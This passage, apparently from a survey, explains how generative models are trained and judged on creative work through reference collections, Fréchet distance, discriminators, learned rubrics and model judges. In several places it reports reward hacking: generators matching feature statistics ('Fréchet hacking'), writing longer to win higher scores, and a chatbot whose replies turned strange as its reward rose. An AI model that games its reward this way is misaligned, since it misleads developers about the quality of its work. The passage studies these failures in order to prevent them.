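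A collection also gives no direct guidance on work it doesn't contain. A thousand landing pages won't show a generator how to design a museum's ticket checkout, though the generator may reuse their colours and typefaces. Dai and colleagues warn that Emu may still struggle with objects it didn't learn well in pretraining. Startsev and colleagues note that training on a narrow collection, such as anime pictures, usually improves a model's output in that style but weakens its other abilities.

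Training a model to imitate living authors also raises a copyright problem. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) found that models fine-tuned on authors' books can reproduce long passages word for word, including passages from other authors' books. Chakrabarty and colleagues checked their excerpts for copying, but a commercial service would have to check every output.

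Even without copied passages, people disagree about whether developers may use the books for training. American copyright law protects an author's expression but not a style. Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that training on one author's works to produce imitations should not count as *fair use*, the exception that allows some copying without permission, because the imitations could replace the author's books in the market. They put the median cost of training a model on one author and generating 100,000 words at $81, before any human editing.

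A judge in a case against Anthropic compared such training to a person who memorises modern classics and writes in a blend of their styles. Chakrabarty and Dhillon reject the comparison because a model copies the books and can imitate thousands of authors in seconds. The experiments offer only indirect evidence of lost sales, because readers chose between short excerpts without knowing their origin or price and might choose differently in a bookshop.

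Finally, the generator can't learn from a collection which features made a work good. If all 1,000 of the museum's example pages have large photographs, the generator will use large photographs, whether they were the reason for choosing those pages or just a fashion among designers. Startsev and colleagues say that people find it hard to explain what makes a picture a good training example, so asking the curator may not reveal which it was.

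The developer can add good pages without large photographs so that such photographs appear less consistently in the collection, but this works only for features that someone has noticed. The developer can also add training on comparisons between two versions of a page that differ in only one respect.

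## Reference collections as a standard to measure against

A museum with a thousand good example pages can let its generator make its own pages and reward it for getting close to the collection, instead of training it to imitate the examples. Nobody then has to score each page, but the method assumes that pages closer to the collection are better, and somebody must decide how to measure closeness.

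### Distances between collections

The most common measure, the *Fréchet distance*, compares two whole collections. A network trained for some other task first turns every work into a list of numbers, its features. For images, this is usually Inception, a classifier that gives 2,048 features per picture, and the resulting score is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. The formula, which Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, apply to images, videos and proteins, is

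FD = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r^½ Σ_g Σ_r^½)^½)

Here μ_r and μ_g are the average features of the reference and generated works. The matrices Σ_r and Σ_g record how much each feature varies and which features vary together, and Tr adds up the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. A lower distance is better. With only one feature, the formula becomes

FD = (μ_r − μ_g)² + (σ_r − σ_g)²

where σ is the standard deviation. Suppose the feature is how dark a page is, on a scale where the museum's example pages have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One generator has a mean of 0 but a standard deviation of only 0.5, so its distance is 0² + 0.5² = 0.25. Another has the right standard deviation but a mean of 0.5, so its distance is 0.5² + 0² = 0.25. The scores are equal, although the first generator makes too many similar pages and the second makes a full range of pages that are slightly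 too dark.

*Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (2018) argues that no single number can capture such different failures, and proposes two. In the version that *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (2019) uses, *precision* is the chance that a generated work falls within the range of the reference works, and *recall* is the chance that a reference work falls within the range of the generated ones. If a collection's range extends two standard deviations either side of its mean, the two generators score as follows:

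| Generator | Fréchet distance | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right mean, half the spread | 0.25 | over 99% | 68% |
| Right spread, mean off by 0.5 | 0.25 | 93% | 93% |

The first generator almost never makes a page that would look out of place in the collection, but it misses about a third of what the collection contains. Developers report precision and recall separately because the remedy for low recall, as in this case, is to increase variety, while the remedy for low precision is to stop the generator from making certain kinds of page.

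*MAUVE* (2021) is a comparable measure for text. Its single score reflects both text that a model writes but people rarely would and text that people write but the model rarely does.

All these measures depend on the reference collection. Lee and Kim investigated why better images can get a worse (higher) FID. They compared pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5 with COCO, a collection of photographs that often show cluttered scenes. When the generator took more steps to refine each picture, ImageReward scores improved but FID got worse. They found that two thirds of the increase in FID came from a single direction in the feature space, running from cluttered scenes to simple pictures of one subject. The extra steps had made the pictures simpler on average, which moved them away from COCO. With some other reference collections, the same change lowers FID.

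The distance also depends on the choice of features. The usual video version barely penalises flicker because its features come from I3D, a network trained to recognise actions. Features from VideoMAE-v2, a newer network, make it more sensitive to flicker.

Until recently, researchers mostly used the Fréchet distance to evaluate finished generators. A reliable estimate takes around 50,000 images, far more than can be processed in one training step. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) made the distance practical for training by keeping running statistics over many recent images while adjusting the generator only through the newest batch of about a thousand. One of the paper's generators reached a Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) of 0.72 on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs.

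ImageNet's held-out test photographs have an FID of 1.68 against its training photographs. By this measure, the generated pictures resemble the training photographs more closely than other real photographs do, yet Yang and colleagues note that generated pictures are still easy to spot. Training with newer features produced better-looking pictures with a worse FID. The researchers therefore propose averaging over six feature networks and dividing each distance by the distance for the held-out photographs. The held-out photographs then score 1, and the best generator scores 1.89.

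*AdvFD* (2026) calls the underlying problem "Fréchet hacking": a generator matches the collection's statistics as measured by one fixed network, but doesn't match the collection in other ways. It adds features that keep changing during training to expose the remaining differences. Even with good features, a low distance is not evidence of originality, because a generator that copied the collection exactly would have a distance of 0.

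### Discriminators as rewards

A distance between collections doesn't provide a separate reward for each of four museum pages. Partly for this reason, *AdaGen* (2026), a method for training image generators, uses a *discriminator* as the reward instead of FID. A discriminator is a network that estimates the probability that a single work came from the reference collection rather than the generator.

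The idea comes from generative adversarial networks, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. The discriminator learns to tell reference works from generated ones, the generator learns to fool it, and the two keep training against each other. The discriminator tries to maximise

E_ref[log D(x)] + E_gen[log(1 − D(x))]

where D(x) is its estimate for work x, and the two terms are averages over reference and generated works. If p_r(x) and p_g(x) are the probabilities of x in the collection and from the generator, the best possible estimate is

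D(x) = p_r(x) / (p_r(x) + p_g(x))

Suppose 35% of the museum's example pages are dark but the generator makes 70% of its pages dark, and nothing else distinguishes the two sets. The discriminator then gives a dark page 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.70) = 0.33 and a light one 0.65 / (0.65 + 0.30) = 0.68. Training pushes the generator towards light pages until the proportions match, whereas a fixed evaluator that scores dark pages higher would keep rewarding them however common they became. Once the proportions match, the discriminator gives every page 0.5, whether it is excellent or dull.

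Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, combined a discriminator with a model that judged quality. They first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 25,000 popular Reddit stories. During reinforcement learning, a story received no reward unless the judge preferred it to a human story for the same prompt. For stories that passed this test, the reward was the discriminator's estimate of how likely it was that a person had written them.

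The model's win rate against human stories rose from 2% to 22%, as judged by GPT-5.5, which was not used in training. Training on the model judge alone gave a slightly higher win rate, but over half of the stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories, and about 30% were overwritten. Adding the discriminator made the stories more varied and their mix closer to that of human stories. The discriminator alone improved the win rate only slightly, so its main contribution seems to have been variety.

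The discriminator's input also affects how stable training is. When Damani and colleagues gave it full stories, it relied heavily on length, and the generator's stories swung between long and short. Training became more stable when a language model first reduced each story to a description of its plot, style and tone.

Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) found something similar in music. In *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, they trained a model to play chords along with a live melody. Versions rewarded mainly for fitting the melody kept repeating a few safe chords. In simulations, adding a discriminator trained on chords from real songs restored much of the variety without spoiling the harmony. Twelve experienced musicians also felt that the new model adapted faster and gave them more control than an earlier system. But that system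 had learned from fewer songs, so only the simulations isolate the discriminator's effect.

A discriminator rewards the generator for resembling whatever is in the collection. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, used one to train Stable Diffusion 3, and expert evaluators found the new model's images more attractive than the original's in 72.4% of comparisons. But the reference images came from another generator, Qwen-Image. Learning to resemble Qwen-Image can help a weaker generator catch up, but it is little help in surpassing Qwen-Image. With collections of anime and science-fiction pictures, the same method changed the generator's style.

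Recognising reference works is also different from judging quality. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) built a discriminator from just eight features of a chatbot's answer, including helpfulness, harmlessness and length, so that a developer can see what affects the score. Although the title refers to imitating humans, GPT-5.1 wrote the reference answers. The discriminator scored a reference answer higher than one from GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, in 83% of comparisons for answers meant for adults and 91% for answers meant for children.

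Wiliński and colleagues then used the discriminator to pick the best of 16 answers from GPT-OSS-20B. A model judge preferred the chosen answer to a random alternative in only 58% of comparisons, excluding ties. They suggest that the 16 answers were too similar for the choice to matter much. Another possible reason is that the discriminator had learned to tell models apart, which may not have helped it tell one model's good answers from its bad ones.

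### Learning written criteria from expert work

A typical discriminator outputs a score without reasons. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (October 2026), Li and colleagues instead learned rubrics, which are lists of weighted written criteria, from expert work. They call the method reinforcement learning from expert-aligned rubrics (RL-XAR).

They began by testing ordinary model judges on scientific writing. They removed one section, such as the introduction, from well-written computer science papers, and asked Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 to write a replacement of about the same length. The same two models acted as judges. When a judge compared the two sections directly, it preferred the AI-written one to the published one in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on which model wrote and which judged. When the judge instead scored each section against a rubric a model had written for that paper, the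 AI-written section won every time.

These rubrics listed the claims, methods and results that a section should mention. As a result, sections that condensed the whole paper scored well, and human authors lost marks for leaving details to the section where they belonged.

Li and colleagues corrected this with a loop that rewrites the instructions for making rubrics. In each round, a model follows the current instructions to write four to six criteria for each paper, without seeing the missing section. A judge scores the human section and a competing AI-written section from 0 to 10 on every criterion. A program multiplies the weighted average by a length factor, which is 1 for sections close to the human length and falls to 0 for those that are much too short or too long. (Without a length limit, models wrote two or three times as much as the humans, and scored higher for it.) The gap is the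 human section's score minus the AI section's score.

Another model, the optimizer, then rewrites the instructions to widen the gap. It receives the scores and the judge's brief reasons, starting with the examples where the human did worst, but not the papers, the sections or any results from held-out papers. Withholding these makes it harder for the optimizer to write criteria that merely describe particular texts. Its own instructions are to widen the gap "for genuine-quality reasons, not superficial tells".

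In the first trial, Muse Spark 1.1 wrote the rubrics and the competing sections and judged the results, and Kimi K2.6 was the optimizer. Li and colleagues used eight papers for learning and five for checking, with four sections from each. On the five held-out papers, the gap between human and model scores began at −4.2, became positive in the fourth round and peaked at +2.76 in the fifth. Over the trial, the average score rose from 3.4 to 5.0 for human sections and fell from 7.6 to 2.7 for the model's, so most of the change came from marking the model down. The peak probably overstates the improvement a little, because Li and colleagues picked the best round using the same five papers.

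The resulting instructions give 35% to 40% of the weight to whether a section keeps to its own purpose. Even one minor detail that belongs elsewhere caps the score for this criterion at 5. The other criteria reward careful selection, brevity and a few precise details.

### Training on the learned criteria

Li and colleagues used the criteria to train Qwen3.5-27B with reinforcement learning on three tasks: writing paper sections, continuing novels from where a passage broke off, and writing sections of Wikipedia articles from a title and a heading. They learned the criteria for novels from lesser-read books by Nobel and early Pulitzer winners, and the criteria for Wikipedia from articles that the site's editors had rated Good or Featured. They also dropped passages that a model could recite from memory.

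A larger Qwen model judged the texts during training, and GPT-5.6 judged the final results. The scores below are relative to the human originals, which count as 10. The last column shows how often people chose the trained model's text and how often they chose the untrained model's in blind comparisons.

| Task | Before training | After training | Best other model | Blind preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
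| Paper sections | 8.1 | 9.6 | 9.4 (Claude 5.5 Opus) | 16 to 2 |
| Novel continuations | 2.8 | 8.2 | 6.8 (Claude 5 Opus) | 19 to 1 |
| Wikipedia sections | 2.7 | 4.0 | 8.9 (GPT-5.6) | – |

The blind preferences are important because the model was graded on the same criteria it was trained on. A split of 16 to 2 would happen by chance less than once in 500 times. But the judges were the researchers, comparing sections from their own papers. They knew the papers well, but they also knew what faults the method was meant to remove and may have recognised the trained model's style. They compared the trained model only with the untrained Qwen model, so these small studies don't show that people prefer its writing to Claude's or to the originals.

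The paper task took more than one round of criteria. After training on the first set, the model scored 11.0 on that set, above the human originals, but only 7.0 on a second set aimed at its remaining faults, down from 10.4 before training. After training on both sets, it scored 10.4 on the second set again and 9.6 on a third set it hadn't trained on. Li and colleagues count only the lowest of the three scores, which makes it harder to do well by satisfying a single set.

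On the second set, eight of the ten models compared scored higher than the humans. The optimizer had searched for differences between human authors and one version of Qwen, and most other models didn't have those faults. Such criteria can help correct that version of Qwen, but they're a poor general measure of good writing. They also need updating as the generator changes. An early experiment on novels trained the rubric writer and the generator at the same time, and raised the score from 2.8 to 6.0.

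Li and colleagues partly blame the poor Wikipedia result on the judge used in training, but the task may also have contributed. A paper supplies most of the facts needed to write its missing section, whereas a model writing an encyclopedia section from a title and a heading has to know the facts already, and better criteria can't provide them.

Their tests show that the strength of the judge matters. Using the learned criteria, GPT-5.6, Muse Spark 1.1 and the larger Qwen model favoured human writing on all three tasks. Qwen3.5-27B favoured it only on papers, and scored AI-written text higher by 0.55 points on novels and 0.39 on Wikipedia. The optimizer also matters. Kimi K2.6 and Claude Opus 5 found criteria that favoured human paper sections, while Muse Spark 1.1 struggled to do so.

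On the learned criteria, human sections beat GPT-5.6's by more when they came from better-written papers. The average lead was 1.39 points for well-written papers, 0.95 for papers of medium quality and 0.37 for poorly written ones. Humans wrote all three groups of papers, so this is good evidence that the criteria measure more than whether a human wrote the text.

This evidence isn't fully independent, though. Li and colleagues had Muse Spark 1.1 rate the writing quality of 400 papers, and used the 13 it rated highest to learn and test the criteria. They relied on one model judge to find expert writing after showing that other model judges preferred AI-written text to expert writing. For the other two tasks, they used prizes and editors' ratings, which are better credentials because they come from people.

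### When the expert's version isn't better

RL-XAR treats every human section as better than its AI-written rival, but Li and colleagues didn't report asking people whether they agreed. A Nobel winner's novel can be a great book and still contain 300 dull words, so some of the AI-written sections may have been better. If so, the ordinary judges were right about those sections, and the loop changed the criteria to reverse correct judgments.

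The assumption also depends on the reader. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment, experts and general readers disagreed about the quality of prompted AI writing, and fine-tuning led even the experts to prefer the AI-written excerpts. A developer could show experts a sample of the pairs without saying which version the model wrote, and drop the pairs where the experts prefer the model's version. This would take some of the human effort the method is meant to save, but far less than having experts judge every training example.

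Even when the expert's version is better, the two texts will differ in ways unrelated to quality. For example, the learned instructions forbid exact numerical results in an abstract beyond "broad gains". Yang and colleagues would lose marks for stating their FID of 0.72, although that number is more informative than "better image quality". A developer can at least read this rule and remove it, which is much harder with a preference encoded in a discriminator's weights.

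Telling the optimizer to ignore superficial signs doesn't guarantee that it will. The risk is higher when the rubric writer can see the human section. In a test on papers with GPT-5.6 as judge, letting the writer see that section widened the gap from 1.79 to 2.49 points, but a rubric written this way may partly describe the section it is supposed to grade.

Directly rewarding signs of human authorship can fail badly. *Echo-N1* (2025) describes a chatbot whose reward depended on whether a language model classified its replies as human-written. The reward kept rising while the replies became strange. Asking for good writing is safer, but it doesn't prevent drift in style. After RL-XAR training on novels, Qwen's average sentence grew from 13 words to 27, although the human authors averaged 17. Its semicolon use rose from far below theirs to about one and a half times theirs.

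Li and colleagues reduced this drift with a program that measures 12 surface features, such as sentence length, paragraphing and punctuation. A feature gets full marks if it is within one standard deviation of its value in the human passage. Beyond that, the mark falls steadily up to four standard deviations. The reward is the rubric score multiplied by the average of these marks. With this change, sentences averaged 20 words and semicolons returned almost exactly to the human rate, while the rubric score stayed at 8.2.

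This makes the text look more like the human passages, but people don't admire a novel for how often it uses semicolons. The passages also come from public-domain books, so some of what the program preserves may just be century-old punctuation habits. A developer who wants contemporary fiction would need to use a newer collection or leave those features out.

Comparing published chapters with their first drafts would test the criteria more strictly. If experts prefer the published version, useful criteria should usually score it higher too. Criteria that only detect human authorship would not distinguish the two, because the same person wrote both.

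## Written criteria and language models as judges

The criteria that Li and colleagues learned from expert texts are ordinary sentences, so a developer who knows what she wants can write such criteria herself. Usually, though, she has only a vague idea of what she wants. A museum, for example, may want a landing page that "looks like us", which no program can check.

In the talk that AI Engineer wrote up, Thais Castello Branco showed how to make such a wish gradable, using the brand of a company called Reducto. A company's designers have already decided which colours, typefaces, spacing and motion belong together, and these decisions can serve as the specification. The developer asks an agent for a new page that follows the specification but differs from the existing pages. The evaluator checks the page against the specification rather than the old pages, because an agent rewarded for resembling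 an old page could copy it. Castello Branco, whose company sells expert data for such training, presented this as a design for a training task, not as a reported result.

A museum could first check a web page with a program that reads its code. The program could confirm that every colour is in the brand guide, that the body text uses the right typeface, that the gaps between elements are multiples of 8 pixels and that no animation lasts longer than half a second. It could also reject pages whose layout nearly matches an existing page's. A vision-language model could judge whether the photographs show the museum's own collection. People would judge whether the page makes anyone want to visit.

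A page can pass all these checks and still be dull, because the brand guide only gives grounds for rejecting a page. The checks can also reject good work. Castello Branco points out that creative excellence sometimes means breaking a rule on purpose, and a program can't distinguish a deliberate break from a mistake, so it is safer to automate only the rules that the designers would never want broken.

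For the parts left to people, she recommends linking each comment to the code it concerns. For example, an expert might write that a heading starts to the left of the text below it, and link this comment to the heading's code. That gives the model a specific problem to fix, whereas it would have to guess what to change if the expert wrote only that the page looks messy.

### From a list of criteria to a reward

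*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal and colleagues, 2025) used lists of criteria as a training reward for medical and scientific questions. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Score Prediction*, give the formula:

r = Σⱼ wⱼcⱼ / Σⱼ wⱼ

A model judge evaluates each criterion separately, setting cⱼ to 1 if the output meets it and 0 otherwise. The reward is the share of criteria met, with each criterion weighted by wⱼ.

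Suppose the request is for a story of at most 500 words about a museum's night guard:

| Criterion | Weight | Story A | Story B |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 500 words | 1 | Yes | No |
| Each event leads to the next | 3 | Yes | No |
| The narrator has a distinctive voice | 2 | No | Yes |
| The ending changes how the reader sees the opening | 2 | No | Yes |

Story A is a brisk hunt for a stolen painting. It is told in stock phrases and stops when the guard finds the painting. Story B is a strange, funny 900-word monologue in which nothing happens until the last line reveals that the guard is one of the exhibits. A scores (1 + 3)/8 = 0.5 and B scores (2 + 2)/8 = 0.5. The stories have no strength in common, but training would push the generator equally towards both. The yes-or-no answers also ignore degree, so a 501-word story fails the length criterion just as a 5,000-word story does.

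The number of criteria on a topic can act as a hidden weight. Jin and colleagues trained a model to grade student essays and write feedback on them, and judged the feedback using 166 yes-or-no criteria in four groups. The criteria count equally, so each group's weight is proportional to its size. Scored the same way, a story rubric with ten questions about plot and two about voice would give plot five times the weight of voice, even if nobody intended that.

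Long rubrics are also expensive. Checking one piece of feedback against all 166 criteria with GPT-5.5 cost about 12 cents, so checking the generator's eight responses to each essay would have cost nearly a dollar. Jin and colleagues used a cheaper judge in training, switched it off whenever the feedback's score exceeded 0.8, and checked again every 30 steps.

They also collected examples of bad feedback by pairing each essay with comments written for a different essay with a similar grade. Such pairs are a useful test for any rubric, because if comments on the wrong essay score well, the criteria are rewarding generic remarks.

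### One rubric for all requests or one for each

Experts can check a fixed rubric once and then use it for every request, but it can't include criteria specific to a single request, such as whether a wedding speech mentions how the couple met. In *Writer-R1*, Zhao, Zu and colleagues (2026) had the language model Qwen3-32B write a separate rubric for each of 19,000 writing requests. The model proposed 15 to 20 criteria, at least half of them specific to the request, then merged overlapping ones until 5 to 8 remained. It then described 5 to 8 levels of performance for each remaining criterion, from clear failure to full success.

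Each level covers two points, and the reward is the total points divided by the maximum. A criterion with eight levels therefore has about 1.6 times the weight of one with five, though nobody chose that weighting either.

The generator takes both the request and its rubric as input. Qwen3-32B wrote five answers to each of about 15,000 requests, and the generator learned to imitate the answer that scored highest on the rubric. Zhao and colleagues then trained the generator with reinforcement learning on the remaining 4,000 or so requests, using Qwen3-32B as the judge. They also trained a small model to write rubrics for new requests, so users don't have to.

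They trained Qwen3-4B in several ways and tested each version on WritingBench, here on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.681 |
| Imitation without rubrics | 0.725 |
| Imitation, rubrics written in a single step | 0.719 |
| Imitation, rubrics written in three steps | 0.816 |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning, single-step rubrics | 0.766 |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning, three-step rubrics | 0.863 |

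With imitation alone, the single-step rubrics were no better than having none. How the rubrics were written made a bigger difference (0.097) than adding reinforcement learning (0.047).

WritingBench also generates criteria for each request, so it suits a model trained to satisfy such criteria, and Jia and colleagues' gibberish had scored well on it. Human ratings are therefore important. Four experts who didn't know which model wrote each text gave the 4-billion-parameter model an average of 0.546 before training and 0.708 afterwards. However, the experts used the same criteria and scoring rules as the model judges, so they may not have marked down faults outside those criteria.

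Some of the gain may come from giving the generator the judge's criteria. Without any further training, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a much larger model, scored 0.796 when it answered directly and 0.864 when it revised its answers using criteria from the small rubric model. If a second draft is practical, a developer might try this before training anything.

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, used a single rubric for all requests but introduced its criteria one at a time. They observed that a model can often recognise a better story than it usually writes. When Qwen3-4B wrote several stories and picked the best by comparing them in pairs, GPT-5.2 preferred that pick to a single attempt more than half the time, and more often as the number of stories grew. They therefore trained Qwen3-4B with a frozen copy of itself as the judge, without human labels or a stronger model.

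As in Pref-GRPO, the judge compares every pair in a group of eight outputs, and each output's win rate becomes its reward. But each comparison covers only one criterion, such as character development. Every 100 steps, training adds a new criterion that gets half the total weight, and the earlier ones split the other half equally. With 13 criteria, the judge makes 364 comparisons per prompt.

The 100-step interval comes from an experiment in which the researchers trained models on a single criterion for 200 steps. The stories kept improving on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked around step 100 and then declined.

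Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained model's story to the original model's 70.5% of the time. On FictionBench, where GPT-5.2 is the judge, the trained model won 73.9% of comparisons with the original. A model trained on single scores for the whole rubric won 57.5%.

Most of this difference came from comparing stories, not from introducing the criteria gradually. The win rate was 69.6% with pairwise comparisons on the whole rubric at once, and 55.7% when the criteria were introduced gradually but stories were scored individually. The order of the criteria also mattered on another benchmark, Creative Writing V3, where three random orders gave win rates between 51% and 72%, although all three did well on FictionBench.

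Motwani and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B to answer health questions and compared their method with separate rubrics for each question. The table gives the improvement over the untrained model on HealthBench, both on the full benchmark and on a subset whose criteria several medical professionals had validated:

| Reward | Full benchmark | Validated subset |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric, all criteria at once | 8.3% | 7.5% |
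| Separate rubric for each question | 13.5% | 10.5% |
| Fixed rubric, gradual criteria, single scores | 13.4% | 23.9% |
| Fixed rubric, gradual criteria, pairwise comparisons | 14.6% | 25.4% |

Separate rubrics beat the fixed rubric when all its criteria were applied at once, but not when they were introduced gradually. The fixed rubric had an advantage, though, because the researchers built its 13 criteria from HealthBench's own grading rubrics. Pairwise comparisons added little here. Motwani and colleagues suggest this is because a judge can check fairly reliably whether an answer lists a treatment's side effects, whereas "a clear plot structure" is easier to compare than to score.

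A fixed rubric probably suits a narrow product, such as a tool that only makes museum pages, because people can read and correct every criterion. Separate rubrics suit a general writing assistant, but 19,000 of them are too many for people to read.

### Length, authorship and predictability

A rubric works only as well as the judge applies it, though some of the judge's errors hardly matter in training. If a judge scores every museum page two points too high, GRPO removes the error by subtracting the group's average. But if it adds two points only to pages with a lot of text, the generator learns to write more text.

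The best-known bias of this kind favors length, and another favors the judge's own writing. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) reports that Wataoka and colleagues (2024) traced the second bias to predictability. Judges gave higher scores than human raters did to text that was easy for the judge to predict, whoever had written it. A model's own text is usually easy for it to predict, so the model scores it higher.

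Motwani and colleagues had a model compare two of its own stories. This prevents the model from favouring one author over another, because it wrote both, but not from favouring the more predictable story.

Training an assistant also makes its writing more predictable. If the same training made models used as judges favor predictable text more strongly, they would score original writing lower. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this in September 2026 with two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. Both families include a base model, a version after supervised fine-tuning, and a version after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. OLMo-2 also has a version after a final stage of reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.

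Every copy wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts. To measure how predictable a story was, the researchers gave it to another language model and calculated the average surprise per token:

S = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, yₜ the token at position t and T the number of tokens. When the OLMo-2 base model scored stories from the Zephyr family, S fell from 2.11 for Zephyr's base model to 1.58 after fine-tuning, which means the typical probability of each token rose from about 12% to 21%. When the Zephyr family's base model scored OLMo-2's stories, S fell by 7% to 9% after fine-tuning.

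Each copy then judged 200 pairs of stories from the other family, in both orders. The researchers estimated how much its choices depended on predictability, controlling for length. When the judges were asked which story was better, no trained judge's preference for the more predictable story grew by as much as one percentage point. However, the data are also compatible with a moderate increase of about five points for the pairs that differed most in predictability.

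OLMo-2's base model already had a slight preference for predictable stories, so a judge may get this preference from pretraining. If so, it would not show up as a change between later training stages.

The researchers also checked that each judge could tell a story from the same words in random order. This turned out to depend on the question:

| Judge | Preferred the intact story when asked which was "more creative" | When asked which was "better" |
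|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 base | 95% | 100% |
| OLMo-2 after fine-tuning | 47% | 97% |
| OLMo-2 after DPO | 47% | 98% |
| OLMo-2 final | 48% | 98% |
| Zephyr base | 88% | 97% |
| Zephyr after fine-tuning | 13% | 88% |
| Zephyr after DPO | 40% | 98% |

When asked about creativity, most of the trained judges tended to pick whichever text came first. The fine-tuned Zephyr model chose the scrambled words 87% of the time. Nik Khah and Bahreini think it treated "creative" as meaning unusual, whether or not the text made sense. Both families are small and old by 2026 standards, and a current frontier model would probably pass this test. But a larger judge could have a milder form of the same error, which a test with scrambled text would be too crude to detect.

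Even when asked which of two stories was better, the language model judges chose the story written for the given prompt over one written for a different prompt only 50% to 70% of the time. Models with this accuracy shouldn't be used to grade whether a story fits its prompt.

The effect of length differed between the families. By the study's estimates, when Zephyr's base model was asked which of two stories was better, a story twice as long as the other gained about 5 percentage points, rising to about 12 after DPO. For OLMo-2, the longer story lost about 5 points at the start and 11 at the end. A standard correction for judges that favour length would make OLMo-2's bias worse, so developers have to measure the bias of the judge they use.

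It is also hard to show that a preference for predictable text is a mistake. In a follow-up, Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to make less predictable stories of equal quality by raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model choose unlikely words more often. They read four pairs without knowing which story was which and preferred the ordinary story every time. One high-temperature story described a river on a map and then described the same river as missing from the map, so a judge would be right to mark that story down.

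Models that judge images may weigh qualities differently than people do. In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson had more than 40 AI researchers compare pairs of pictures overall and on six attributes. GPT-4o agreed with people most about whether the requested objects were present (a kappa of 0.23) and least about style (0.11). Object accuracy was the only attribute without a strong link to overall preference in people's ratings, but the link was strong in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Both models are now old, but a developer can avoid the problem with any judge by asking for a separate score on each attribute and choosing the weights herself.

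### Predicting what researchers think of research proposals

*TASTE: Can AI Models Judge AI Safety Research Proposals?* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models can predict which of two proposals experienced researchers prefer. It is unrelated to *TASTE*, the graphic-design dataset from Zhu and colleagues. As with stories, someone choosing between proposals has no correct answer to check against at the time.

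Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in reply to 45 questions about AI safety. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four people scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Before the discussions, a researcher's preference matched that of a colleague from the other pair only 53% of the time, about as often as guessing would. Agreement was 68% among revised judgments in which the researcher reported strong confidence. The final test included only confident judgments with a gap of at least two points, and used each proposal in at most ten pairs. Estimated human accuracy on the remaining 92 pairs is 77%.

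The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%. The other models' scores were within the range that guessing could produce, and the lowest was about 41%. With 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so the ranking means little. But even Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were then among the best models on general tests of AI agents, scored near chance.

The 77% applies only to pairs that the filters had selected for a clear human preference. It is also an indirect comparison, because the researchers who checked a label often hadn't read both proposals. Baig and colleagues' summary gives 83% for the 50 pairs in which one other person had scored both proposals. These figures don't show that researchers can reliably rank any two proposals, and the initial 53% suggests that they can't.

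A reader on LessWrong objected that both the researchers and the models had too few resources to judge the proposals. The researchers spent about six minutes reading each proposal and four discussing it, and the models couldn't search the web. With more time, the researchers might have changed their minds, which would have changed the labels.

Models do much better when they are scored on experimental results. *TasteVal* (October 2026) gives a model a fixed research problem and measures how much computing it needs to reach a given score by designing experiments and learning from the outcomes. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt across eight tasks, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Designing experiments is a different skill from choosing between proposals, so this result is compatible with models' low agreement with experts on the 135 proposals.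 That low agreement doesn't prove poor judgment, because nobody carried out the proposals to see which would have worked.

### What better instructions and calibration can fix

Some of these faults have easy remedies. Besides running each comparison in both orders, a developer can use a judge from a different model family, which reduces bias towards the generator's own writing. She can also estimate the effect of length from a sample of human judgments and subtract it. Replacing "more creative" with "better" raised the fine-tuned Zephyr judge's score on the scrambled stories from 13% to 88%, though the new question is no longer specifically about creativity. More concrete questions, such as whether a reader would have guessed the ending, might keep the focus on creativity.

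Giving the judge the instructions that people received can also help. On the research proposals, the researchers' rubric raised Fable 5 from 46% to 60% and Claude Opus 4.8 from 40% to 55%, but GPT-5.6 Sol only from 46% to 48%. More reasoning raised Fable 5 from 48% to 60% but did not consistently improve any other model.

Adding examples of researchers' preferences to the rubric raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 48% to 54% but lowered Claude Opus 5's from 51% to 41%. In their written explanations, models given examples often relied on shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher seemed to like.

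Language models don't always follow explicit instructions when judging. The rubric said not to focus on how well a proposal answered the original question, but models still did so when both proposals answered the same question. Removing the question from the prompt raised accuracy on these pairs by 17 percentage points, but there were only 18 pairs, so this is about three more correct choices.

Calibration can't fix a judge that ranks outputs in the wrong order. Suppose people rate three museum pages 4, 6 and 8, and a judge rates them 7, 8 and 9. Doubling the judge's score and subtracting 10 recovers the human ratings. If the judge instead rates them 8, 7 and 9, no formula that preserves the judge's order can rank the first two pages correctly. The developer then needs to find out which feature of the pages is skewing the judge's scores, and either correct for it, write a more specific criterion,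 or have people make that part of the decision.

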